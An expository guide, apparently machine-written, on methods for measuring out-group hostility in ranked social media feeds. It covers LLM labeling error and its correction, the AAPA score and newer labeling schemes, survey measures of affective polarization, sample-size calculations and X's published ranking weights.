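The model and the expert agreed on 33 + 58 = 91 comments, so $p_o$ is 0.758. The model labeled 59 of the 120 comments "yes" and the expert labeled 36 "yes", so by chance both labels would be "yes" for (59/120) × (36/120), or 14.8% of comments. Both would be "no" for (61/120) × (84/120), or 35.6%. Adding these gives a $p_e$ of 0.503, and kappa is (0.758 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or 0.51. Kappa between the expert and the majority of the human annotators was 0.73.

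Kappa does not show the direction of errors. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, the model labeled the comment hostile and the expert did not, so the model's count of hostile comments was 64% higher than the expert's. If the disagreements had split evenly, kappa would have been about the same, but the two counts would have matched.

Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) also depends on how common the label is. Pairs of annotators agreed on 95.1% of comments supporting the AfD, a far-right party, but on only 72.9% of comments about migration policy. Kappa was nearly the same for both (0.50 and 0.51), because hostile labels were rare in the first group and chance alone would have produced high agreement there. So a kappa from one collection of posts can't be assumed to hold when the same definition is applied to another.

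### When a model takes policy criticism for hostility

Language models are cheap enough to label a whole dataset. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974 comments about immigration for $28, while human labels for 5,000 of them cost $416. The model applies the same prompt to every comment, so the prompt's wording is very important.

GPT-5.2 labeled 30.2% of the comments anti-immigrant when given a one-question prompt, and 21.8% when given the two questions that the annotators had answered. The drop varied by topic. For comments on welfare and economic competition, the share fell from 62% to 34%, which was within a percentage point of the human rate.

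Some of those extra labels resulted from the prompt's wording, though the headline figure alone doesn't show this. The one-question prompt defined "anti-immigrant" to include opposition to immigration policies and calls for stricter borders, so a model that followed its instructions would not separate disagreement from hostility.

Better questions didn't solve the problem in every case. On comments about border control, every version of the models applied the anti-immigrant label more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. There were few such comments, and the annotators often disagreed about them, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that border vocabulary and a negative tone trigger the label regardless of what the comment argues.

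The expert's notes on the 120 comments describe the same confusion. Several comments took, in the expert's words, a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation" of migrants. In other cases the comment was too vague to be about anyone in particular, and the model had supplied the immigrants itself. (Nobody in the study could see the videos that people were commenting on, so some references were out of reach for humans too.)

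This error can seriously distort a feed audit. Suppose a ranked feed carries more posts about the border than a chronological one, but the posts are no more hostile. A model with this error would still measure more out-group animosity in the ranked feed.

### The AAPA score, step by step

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, needed labels within seconds, for a field experiment that moved posts up or down in people's X feeds. Their instrument looks for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA) in four steps:

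1. **Filter for political posts.** A small language model picks out posts about officials, activists, social issues, news or current events. In a test on 300 posts that people had labeled, it found 90.5% of the political ones.
2. **Check eight kinds of expression.** GPT-3.5 Turbo answers eight separate yes-or-no questions about each political post, each with its own definition.
3. **Add them up.** Every yes is worth one point, so scores run from 0 to 8.
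4. **Flag at four or more.**

Before the experiment changed anything, 32% of the posts participants saw were political. The instrument flagged about a third of these, or 10.6% of all posts in the feed.

The eight kinds began as survey measures of people's own attitudes. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, turned them into definitions for judging posts. Only three of them directly concern hostility toward the other side:

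| Kind of expression | Definition | Hostile to the out-group? |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | Yes |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Not necessarily |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | Yes |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore democratic practices to elect one's own side | Not necessarily |
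| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | Not necessarily |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | No, it covers everyone |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | Yes |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism about facts that suit the other party | Not necessarily |

The last kind is the most loosely defined. Under its prompt, such messages may also "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes almost any opinion column.

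A post can therefore reach four points without expressing dislike of anyone. Consider this invented example: "No more deals. Shut the early-voting sites, back Harlan for governor, and ignore their phony turnout figures." If Harlan has promised to shut those sites, the post gets one point each for support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts. "Conservatives enjoy seeing families lose their homes. They are the enemy" is plainly hostile, but a strict labeler might give it points only for animosity, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. That makes three points, too few for the post to be flagged.

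Piccardi and colleagues found that animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to appear in the same posts. Those four are just enough to meet the threshold, so many hostile posts probably do meet it, with "distrust of people in general" as the fourth yes. Support for violence tends to appear with the other two antidemocratic kinds, but those three together fall one short. Because every yes has equal weight, a post that only endorses violence scores the same as one that only gives a one-sided account of the budget.

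AAPA is meant to cover threats to democracy as well as animosity, so "10.6% of the feed was AAPA" doesn't necessarily mean that 10.6% of the feed was hostile to the other party. This doesn't make AAPA a bad instrument for its intended purpose.

The evidence for its accuracy is mostly indirect. Jia and colleagues' human annotators agreed closely on a prepared set of political posts. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that can handle graded scores and more than two annotators, was 0.895. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ones, so posts that people scored high tended to get high scores from the model too. That doesn't establish that a threshold of four is in the right place, because a model that scored every post two points too high would have the same correlation and flag many more posts.

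The field experiment also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, because it was faster. If an answer took longer than eight seconds, the software recorded that kind of expression as absent, so one slow reply could lower a post's count from four to three. Counts could also be too high, because the model received the text of any quoted post along with the author's own words. Someone who quoted an abusive post to condemn it could therefore have the abuse counted in their own post.

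### Sorting hostile posts by kind

Newer schemes keep the labels separate instead of adding them up. For *POLAR* (2025), Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues collected more than 110,000 texts in 22 languages. Crowd workers and trained native speakers answered up to three questions about each text: whether it was polarized; if so, whether the division was political, racial or ethnic, religious, about gender or sexuality, or something else; and how the polarization was expressed. The options for the last question were stereotypes, vilification, dehumanization, extreme language, lack of empathy, and invalidation, which means denying a group's identity or existence.

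Human judgment is worth paying for on texts that convey hostility without hostile words. One such text was about getting a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to wait in line at the hospital. All three annotators confidently called it polarized because they recognized a jibe about the privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy. The annotators split over a text asking whether new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote, another text on the border between discussing a policy and discussing the people it affects.

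Agreement ranged from 0.10 in German to 0.83 in Khmer, with English at 0.39. The share of texts labeled polarized ran from 11% in Hausa to 91% in Khmer, but we can infer little about Nigeria or Cambodia from these figures, because the team searched for contentious events and sometimes used language models to raise the share of polarized texts. The definition of polarization is also broader than out-group animosity. It covers increasingly extreme opinions as well as conflict between groups, and "extreme language" can include words such as "always" and "best".

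*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used the dataset, which has 110,656 items. The competition drew over 1,000 participants. On the first question, the best entries often scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right. They did worse in Khmer, Burmese, Italian and German. The Khmer result is surprising because its annotators agreed with each other more than those for any other language, though 91% of the Khmer texts were labeled polarized, which left few counterexamples to learn from.

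Identifying the type of division in a post is much harder than detecting it. In the POLAR team's tests of small language models on English, the best scores were 0.80 for detecting division, 0.43 for identifying its type and 0.49 for identifying how it was expressed. A researcher could reasonably use such a model to count polarized posts in English, but not to identify which ones dehumanize people.

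Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, start from theories of how hostility works. They label six mechanisms:

- **Boundary construction** sets a group apart from "us".
- **Threat construction** presents it as a danger.
- **Scapegoating** blames it for social problems.
- **Negative evaluation** expresses contempt for it.
- **Dehumanization** denies its members' humanity or moral standing.
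- **Action orientation** calls for harmful treatment of it or makes such treatment seem acceptable.

Two trained annotators labeled 100 posts for each of the six mechanisms, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.643. The team then used a language model to label 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and X during the 2024 US election. Within a story, contempt and calls for action tended to appear early and scapegoating last. Adding the six mechanisms into one score would hide this pattern.

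Unlike AAPA, this scheme covers all kinds of groups and separates blame from contempt. But its definition of hostility includes some policy positions. The example of action orientation is "Criminal illegal aliens should be detained and deported", which many voters would call a view on immigration policy. The example of scapegoating is a complaint about money going to Israel while citizens can't afford healthcare, which plenty of people would call an argument about spending. Two annotators can agree perfectly on such posts and still be counting what a critic would call political disagreement.

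Ferrara separates whether a post is hostile from whom it attacks. A tweet counts as hostile only if a language model labels it hostile to some out-group under both a permissive and a strict prompt. A fixed rule then sorts the hostile tweets, mostly by target, into attacks on identity, political opponents and states. This avoids asking anyone whether a post "is hate", the question experts disagree on most.

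The sorting is imperfect, with a kappa of 0.52 against an expert, but it can reveal differences that a single hostility rate would hide. Identity attacks made up 68.0% of the hostile tweets in one campaign attributed to Russia, while partisan attacks made up 94.2% of those in one attributed to Venezuela. This design is the most useful of these for auditing partisan hostility in a feed, because it can exclude attacks on foreign governments while keeping insults to the other party's voters. AAPA's main advantage over it is that an experiment has linked AAPA posts to how people feel about the other side.

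### Correcting a measured rate for labeling errors

Every labeler makes mistakes, but a researcher can correct the total if they know the labeler's sensitivity (the share of hostile posts that get flagged) and specificity (the share of other posts that don't). If we treat the expert's labels in the TikTok table as the truth, Qwen3.5 had a sensitivity of 33/36, or 0.92, and a specificity of 58/84, or 0.69.

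The flagged posts are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Rearranging gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of the posts in a feed as hostile. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Of 1,000 posts, about 93 are hostile, and the model catches 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 907, so more than a third of its 120 flags are wrong.

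If the model has the same error rates on a chronological feed and flags 9% of its posts, the corrected figure is 5.3%. The ranked feed's raw rate is a third higher than the chronological feed's (12% against 9%), but its corrected rate is three-quarters higher. The raw comparison therefore understates the amplification even when the error rates are equal in both feeds.

If a model's error rates differ between two feeds, equally hostile feeds can appear to differ in hostility. Suppose 5.3% of posts in each feed are hostile, but the ranked feed has more angry posts about policy, so the model's specificity is 0.92 there and 0.95 in the chronological feed. The model would flag 11.8% of the ranked feed and 9% of the chronological one. Researchers should therefore check the model's labels against human judgments in each feed separately.

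Flags are nearly useless when the event is rare. If one post in 1,000 calls for violence, a model with the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 that scans 100,000 posts would catch 80 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 4,995 other posts. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be right, and the observed rate of 5.1% would be about fifty times the true rate of 0.1%. Even with a specificity of 0.99, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

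The formula would recover the true rate of 0.1% if specificity were known exactly, but specificity always has to be estimated. Checking 300 harmless posts by hand would measure a specificity of 0.95 only to within a couple of percentage points. An estimate of 0.96 would give a corrected rate of 1.4%, and an estimate of 0.94 would give a negative rate. For something this rare, it is better to have people check the posts the model flagged and count the ones it flagged correctly, though this leaves out any posts the model missed.

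The formula also fails when error rates come from posts unlike those in the feed. Qwen3.5 flagged 30.6% of the full set of TikTok comments. With the specificity of 0.69 from the expert's sample, the formula gives a true rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. That sample contained an unusually high share of difficult comments, so the model's false-alarm rate was higher on it than it would be on the whole set.

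Gerard and colleagues built their test set in a similar way, making 44% of the cases positive so that there would be enough examples of each mechanism. On this set, 70% of their best model's flags were right, and the model found 93% of the real cases. Those figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 31% of the negative cases. If only 5% of the posts in a feed used a given mechanism and the error rates stayed the same, about 14% of the flags would be right. The 70% therefore can't be carried over to a feed, although the model would probably do better than 14% because ordinary harmless posts are easier to classify than those in the test set.

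One remedy is to draw separate random samples of the posts the model flagged and those it didn't, have people label both without seeing the model's answers, and weight the results by each group's share of the whole collection. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026), a study of Bluesky posts, used this kind of weighting to check a model's topic labels. In the feed where the model flagged 12% of posts, people might find that 62% of the flagged posts and 2% of the rest are hostile. The estimated true rate is then 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 9.2%. The researcher doesn't have to assume that error rates measured on another set of posts apply to this one.

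## Measuring how people feel about the other side

Labels on posts can't show how the posts affect readers, so researchers also survey people, usually with a feeling thermometer. The standard index of affective polarization is the gap between a person's ratings of the two sides, but some researchers use the rating of the other side alone.

### What a falling gap can hide

The gap is popular partly because it is convenient. It takes only two questions, and long-running surveys such as the American National Election Studies often include both, as Campos and Federico (2025) note in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*. But very different changes in feeling can produce the same change in the gap. Suppose someone starts by rating their own side 80 and the other side 30:

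| | Own side | Other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Warms to the other side | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| Cools toward their own side | 74 | 30 | 44 |
| Cools toward both | 68 | 24 | 44 |

In the last row, the person likes the other side less than before, but the gap has still narrowed by 6 degrees, the same as in the row where they came to like the other side more.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. The average gap between users' thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party, which was about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.48 degrees. The researchers also measured feelings toward each party separately, combining the thermometer with a question about friendship. Users warmed to the other party by 0.025 SD and cooled toward their own by 0.028 SD. Neither change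 was statistically significant on its own, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing came from a drop in hostility toward the other party.

Out-group warmth alone, which Piccardi and colleagues used, avoids this problem. But someone who becomes disgusted with politics in general may rate both sides lower, and their lower rating of the other side would look like partisan hostility. Asking about both sides takes only one extra question, so studies should report the two ratings separately.

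Both measures work less well for people who are already very hostile. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), a control group of Democrats who chatted with a bot about cats and dogs rated Republicans 17 out of 100 on average. Anyone who already answers 0 can't go lower, so in a group like this a thermometer is better at detecting a feed that reduces hostility than one that increases it.

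### Friends, traits and violence

Stray and colleagues measured social distance by asking people how comfortable they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, with having friends from each party. *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization*, which reports five experiments in three countries, asked about a colleague, a neighbor and a relative by marriage. It also used trait ratings, in which people judge whether the other side's supporters are, for example, honest, intelligent, hypocritical or selfish.

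Questions about partisan violence measure something much more extreme than dislike. Stray and colleagues used 101-point scales to ask when, if ever, it is OK for a person's own party to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, and how far violence for political goals is justified. They also asked how an average member of the other party would answer. This measures what people believe about their opponents, and people can believe their opponents support violence without supporting it themselves.

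Stray's team also built a combined index from the thermometer and the friendship question. They standardized every answer so that the 101-point scale wouldn't outweigh the 7-point one. For each question, they then took the difference between the answers about the two parties, and averaged the two differences. Averaging removes some of the noise in single answers, but the result is harder to interpret than a difference in degrees.

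The same experience can shift these measures by quite different amounts. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, a discussion raised sympathy for the other side's supporters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale (0.43 standard deviations), but comfort with having them as friends by only 0.5 points (0.17 standard deviations). This may be because people find it easier to revise an opinion of a group than to picture a change in their own social lives.

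Campos and Federico think a single warmth score leaves out too much. Their nine-question scale has three questions on each of three attitudes: othering (believing that the parties' supporters are fundamentally different), aversion (disliking and avoiding the other side) and moralization (seeing one's own partisanship as a reflection of fundamental values). The attitudes are related, but they don't always predict the same outcomes. The scale is promising for surveys, but nine questions are too many to ask between two posts in a feed.

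### After each post, or weeks later

Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about roughly 20 tweets each from their own timelines (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). If a user considered a tweet political, the researchers asked how it made the user feel about "people or groups on the Left", and then about those on the Right. Users answered on a scale from "much worse" (−2) to "much better" (+2), with "the same as before" at 0.

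This question links a feeling to a particular post, which a later survey can't do. It can also detect brief irritation that would be gone by the next day. Each person judged tweets from both the ranked and the chronological feed, mixed in random order. If someone already detests Republicans, that dislike affects their ratings of both sets of tweets, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared.

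However, the answers can't be added up across tweets. Someone who answers "worse" ten times in a row doesn't necessarily feel much worse by the end, since each answer may reflect the same existing dislike. Some people may also answer "worse" just to say that a tweet showed the other side behaving badly. The setting is also artificial, because the survey told people to aim for no more than a minute or two per tweet, and people scrolling through a feed spend far less time than that on most tweets. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, but they acknowledge that fatigue may still have affected the answers.

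A survey weeks later measures the feelings that remain after people stop using the feed. It can include the cumulative effect of posts they have forgotten and of posts that an altered feed no longer shows them. But a feed can make people feel worse as they read each post and have no detectable effect in a survey three months later, and both measurements can be correct.

Piccardi and colleagues put a slider in the feed that asked Democrats how they felt "at the moment" about Republicans, and Republicans how they felt about Democrats. The slider started empty and showed no number, so that people wouldn't anchor on a figure. Showing people fewer hostile posts raised their warmth by 3.24 degrees on this slider and by 2.11 degrees in a survey the day after the study ended. The confidence intervals (1.21 to 5.27 and 0.15 to 4.06) overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance, though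 it might mean that part of the effect was momentary. Stray and colleagues put a similar question in feeds and found no significant effect, possibly because few people answered.

### Whom people have in mind

A person who rates "Republicans" might be thinking of senators or of their neighbors. In *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* (2019), Druckman and Levendusky varied whether the feeling thermometer named the party, its politicians or its voters. Respondents felt warmer toward the other side's voters than toward the party or its politicians, according to Campos and Federico. A thermometer that names only the party may therefore mostly measure feelings about politicians.

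This matters for research on feeds because many political posts are about politicians. A post about a corrupt senator could lower someone's rating of "the Republican Party" without changing how they feel about its voters. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to rate the other party's voters on the thermometer. Milli and colleagues' survey used the wording "people or groups on the Left", which could mean voters, politicians or an activist group.

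A study's choice of target can also determine whether it finds an effect. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, participants assigned to such news became more negative toward people who disagreed with them on several specific issues, including immigration, but not toward the opposing party or ideology.

Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, argue that vague questions exaggerate hostility because they encourage people to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side. This is a flaw when measuring how Americans treat each other, but less clearly so when studying feeds, since a feed full of the other side's worst posts might cause harm by making the stereotype worse.

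### Does dislike lead to anything?

There is only weak evidence for a major worry about affective polarization, that people who despise the other side will stop accepting elections it wins. Campos and Federico cite two studies that found little connection between the thermometer gap and respect for democratic norms, and one that found a connection. Their own scale correlates with support for antidemocratic acts by politicians and for political violence, but that support is also measured by survey answers, and the correlation doesn't show that dislike causes it. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the polarization index fell slightly, but support for violence did not change significantly.

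Researchers can get closer to measuring behavior by making people act on their answers. Lira Luttges and colleagues had people choose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death, and then do whichever they chose. In the control group, 61% chose the conversation. That nearly four in ten chose to reflect on death suggests strong aversion. This is more convincing evidence than a slider rating, although avoiding a political chat with a stranger is still much less serious than refusing to accept an election result.

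### More than two parties

In a country with many parties, researchers have to decide which ones count as the other side. Campos and Federico describe three common approaches, shown in the first three rows below. The fourth uses a voter's least favorite party, which *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* asked its Polish participants to rate. Take an invented voter who gives their own party 80, its ally 70, a moderate opponent 40 and a hard-line opponent 10:

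| Formula | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Own party minus the average of all the others | 80 − 40 | 40 |
| Own party minus the average of parties outside its bloc | 80 − 25 | 55 |
| Own bloc minus the opposing bloc | 75 − 25 | 50 |
| Own party minus the least favorite party | 80 − 10 | 70 |

The same four ratings give a gap of anywhere from 40 to 70 degrees. The first formula's result also depends on how many parties there are. If a fringe party appears and this voter rates it 0, their gap rises from 40 to 50, although they feel the same about everyone else. Researchers can still compare a treatment group with a control group in one country, since both rate the same parties, but comparing gaps between countries is risky.

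The Polish participants also rated supporters and opponents of the government. These ratings may better capture a country's main political divide when it doesn't closely follow party lines.

### Guessing what the study is about

People who work out what a researcher hopes to find may adjust their answers to help. At the end of their experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the browser extension had affected their experience of X. About 74% said they noticed no effect, and the share was similar in every group. The team also trained a classifier to predict from these answers whether a person's feed had been altered, and it did no better than chance.

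This is good evidence that people didn't notice the changes to their feeds. They may still have guessed what the study was about, since they kept seeing a slider question about the other party. But the control groups saw it too, so guessing the topic should have affected the treatment and control groups about equally.

Milli and colleagues told participants that they were studying Twitter's personalization algorithm. The survey didn't say which feed each tweet came from, so a participant who wanted to make the algorithm look bad would have had to guess which tweets it had chosen. Experiments with chatbots are harder to disguise, because a person who has just spent ten minutes talking to a bot that plays a Republican, and then has to rate Republicans, can probably guess what the researchers are testing.

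### How big is a degree?

Degrees are the easiest unit to understand, and there is now a benchmark for judging the size of a change. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments designed to reduce partisan animosity and found an average shift of 5.4 degrees on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. Most of these treatments were deliberate attempts to change feelings, so a change of 1 or 2 degrees from reordering a feed isn't surprisingly small.

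The size of an SD depends on a study's design as well as on who took part. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022), talking with someone from the opposing party about their idea of a perfect day raised people's warmth by 9 degrees, or 0.34 SD. One of the chatbot experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues raised it by 4.3 degrees, or 0.37 SD. The second effect is about half as large in degrees but slightly larger in SDs, probably because the experiment compared the same people before and after and divided by the spread of their changes, which is usually much smaller than the spread of their ratings.

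The per-post question has an even smaller standard deviation (SD), about 0.21 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Milli and colleagues found that tweets from the ranked feed made people feel worse about the other side by 0.17 SD, or roughly 0.04 points. The size of this effect cannot be meaningfully compared with the 0.027 SD drop in Stray and colleagues' polarization index, because the two figures measure different things in different units.

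Researchers also translate effects into years of rising polarization, by dividing the effect by an average yearly change:

| Study | Change in degrees | Stated equivalent | Implied change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | 1.48 | About 2.5 years | 0.6 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 2.11 | 3 years | 0.7 |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | 4.3 | 8 years | 0.54 |
| Santoro and Broockman | 9 | Over 20 years | Under 0.45 |

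The yearly rate of change differs from study to study. At Piccardi and colleagues' rate, Santoro and Broockman's 9 degrees would equal about 13 years of change instead of more than 20.

The comparison also assumes that polarization rose at a constant rate, and that the study's participants and questions resemble those in the national surveys. The divisor must match the outcome, because the gap (first row) and warmth toward the other side (the other three rows) may change at different rates.

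Saying that an experiment "reversed 20 years of polarization" is misleading mainly because the experimental effects are short-lived, while polarization changed how a whole country felt over decades. Santoro and Broockman's 9-degree increase in warmth had vanished when they surveyed people again three months later, and most of the warmth in Lira Luttges and colleagues' follow-up experiment faded within a week.

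### How many people a study needs

Small effects need large samples. For two equal groups, the standard formula is

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{SD}^2}{\text{shift}^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, which is called 80% power. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' cats-and-dogs group, ratings of Republicans had an SD of 19.8. To detect a 2-degree shift with that spread, a study needs 2 × 7.84 × 392 / 4, or about 1,540 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a 1-degree shift would take four times as many people.

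Surveying people before the experiment greatly reduces the sample needed, because most of the spread in ratings comes from differences between people that already existed. If the earlier ratings have a correlation of *r* with the later ones, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, so about 550 people per group would be enough.

Piccardi and colleagues used a pre-survey, and their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 12.4 degrees after adjusting for it. By the formula, they needed about 600 people per group to detect a 2-degree effect with 80% power. Their main analysis of the reduced-exposure experiment had 622 people in total, so it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect that size. They had planned for 95% power, based on a pilot with 70 people. When power is this low, estimates that reach significance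 tend to be too large, so the true effect may well be smaller than 2.11 degrees. Their parallel experiment, which showed people more hostile posts, lends the result some support because it found a change of similar size in the opposite direction.

The choice of question also affects how many people a study needs. In Stray and colleagues' data, the thermometer gap had a standard deviation (SD) of 35, compared with 19.8 for out-group warmth. Detecting a 2-degree change in the gap without a pre-survey would therefore take about 4,800 people per group, three times as many as for out-group warmth. In the British discussion experiment, the effect on comfort with friends, measured in SDs, was 0.4 times the effect on sympathy, so a study relying on the friendship question would need over six times as many people as one relying on the sympathy question.

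All these figures are for people who finish the study. Of the 9,386 people in Stray and colleagues' sample, 3,739 completed the final survey. At that rate, a team that needs 550 people in each group at the end has to start with almost 1,400 per group.

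## Comparing a ranked feed with a baseline

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers collect the posts a user would see with and without it, and apply the same measure to both sets. Without this comparison, they can't tell whether hostile posts appear in a feed because of the ranking or because the user follows hostile people.

### How the software scores a post

To score a post for a user, the software behind an engagement-based feed multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like or a reply, by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

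$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \times P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}} \times P(\text{reply}) + \dots + w_{\text{report}} \times P(\text{report})$$

Actions that signal dislike of a post have negative weights. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists the weights that Twitter published in April 2023, taken from Twitter's documentation. A like was worth 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Negative feedback, such as asking to see fewer posts like this one, was worth −74, and a report −369.

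Suppose the software is scoring two posts for the same user. One is a friend's photo of a new kitchen. In the other, a commentator the user follows calls the user's party a gang of thieves. The user might well reply angrily to the second post.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
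| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.2% | −0.148 |
| **Score** | | | **0.077** | | **0.277** |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult scores 3.6 times as high because of the predicted replies. A predicted reply adds the same number of points whether it would be a compliment or abuse. Predicted negative feedback lowers the score. If the probability of negative feedback on the insult were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the insult would score 0.055 and rank below the photo.

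The weights alone therefore don't determine how often hostile posts rank above other posts. That also depends on the predicted probabilities, which come from a model trained on users' past behavior. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* similarly argues that models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

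### What X has published since 2023

X didn't keep the 2023 code up to date, according to Social Media Today, but it published a new version in January 2026. X's documentation describes the same basic method, a weighted combination of predicted actions, with a newer model making the predictions. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on August 13.

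JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had a weight of only 5, and a report had a weight of −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes and reports, so one report does not cancel out 468 likes, as some people concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to make any difference.

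The August code also raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. This can change the order of the two posts in the example. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the August weight for "not interested" as −43.2. If we treat all negative feedback as "not interested" and leave out reposts, which are equally likely for both posts, the insult scores 0.074 and the photo 0.048. If the friend and the user follow each other, the photo scores 0.108 and ranks first.

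Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that this was the purpose of the change. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", and that boosting friends' posts had reduced it by an order of magnitude. The quoted post gives no data for the reduction. Bier also called the change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 points to the reply weight, which makes it four times as large.

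The weights keep changing. By December 2026, according to Mick, a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. X had also written code to ignore predicted replies for posts it labels as pushing people to reply. Mick thinks the code is probably active but couldn't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code. The audits described below took place in 2023 and 2024, so their results may not apply to X's current feed.

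### Turning two feeds into one number

Amplification is the difference between how much of some content a ranked feed shows and how much a baseline shows. To estimate it, researchers average a measure over each user's ranked posts, subtract the same user's average for the baseline posts, and then average these differences across users. They then divide by the SD of the users' baseline averages:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{average over users of (ranked average} - \text{baseline average)}}{\text{SD of the users' baseline averages}}$$

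Here is an invented case with four users and ten posts from each feed:

| User | Hostile posts, chronological | Hostile posts, ranked | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleo | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Dev | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.10** | **0.15** | **0.05** |

The baseline shares are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so their SD is 0.1. The ranked feed contains one more hostile post in every twenty than the baseline, a difference of 0.05, so amplification is 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5 SD. Because the SD depends on the sample, an audit should report the raw shares as well.

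Milli and colleagues used only the baseline's standard deviation, rather than pooling it with the ranked feed's, so that they could compare multiple rankings with the baseline on the same scale.

### What the chronological baseline controls for

A chronological baseline allows each user's ranked feed to be compared with the same user's unranked feed. Someone who follows a lot of angry activists will have angry posts in both feeds, and so will everyone on the day of a political scandal. These influences largely cancel out in the difference between the two feeds. The studies that correlate out-group words with sharing can't remove them this way, because they have no record of what each user's feed would have looked like without ranking.

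Ranking also influences the chronological feed used as a baseline. People follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed, and they may learn to write posts that do well there. If both habits favor hostile posts, the chronological feed will already include some of the ranking's long-term effect, and the comparison will understate that effect.

A chronological feed has its own biases. An account that posts forty times a day takes up far more of it than one that posts weekly. If hostile accounts post more often than others, a ranked feed could look mild by comparison even if it contains a lot of hostile content.

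On X, the chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, while the ranked feed also includes posts from other accounts. A simple comparison of the two therefore measures the combined effect of adding those posts and reordering the rest.

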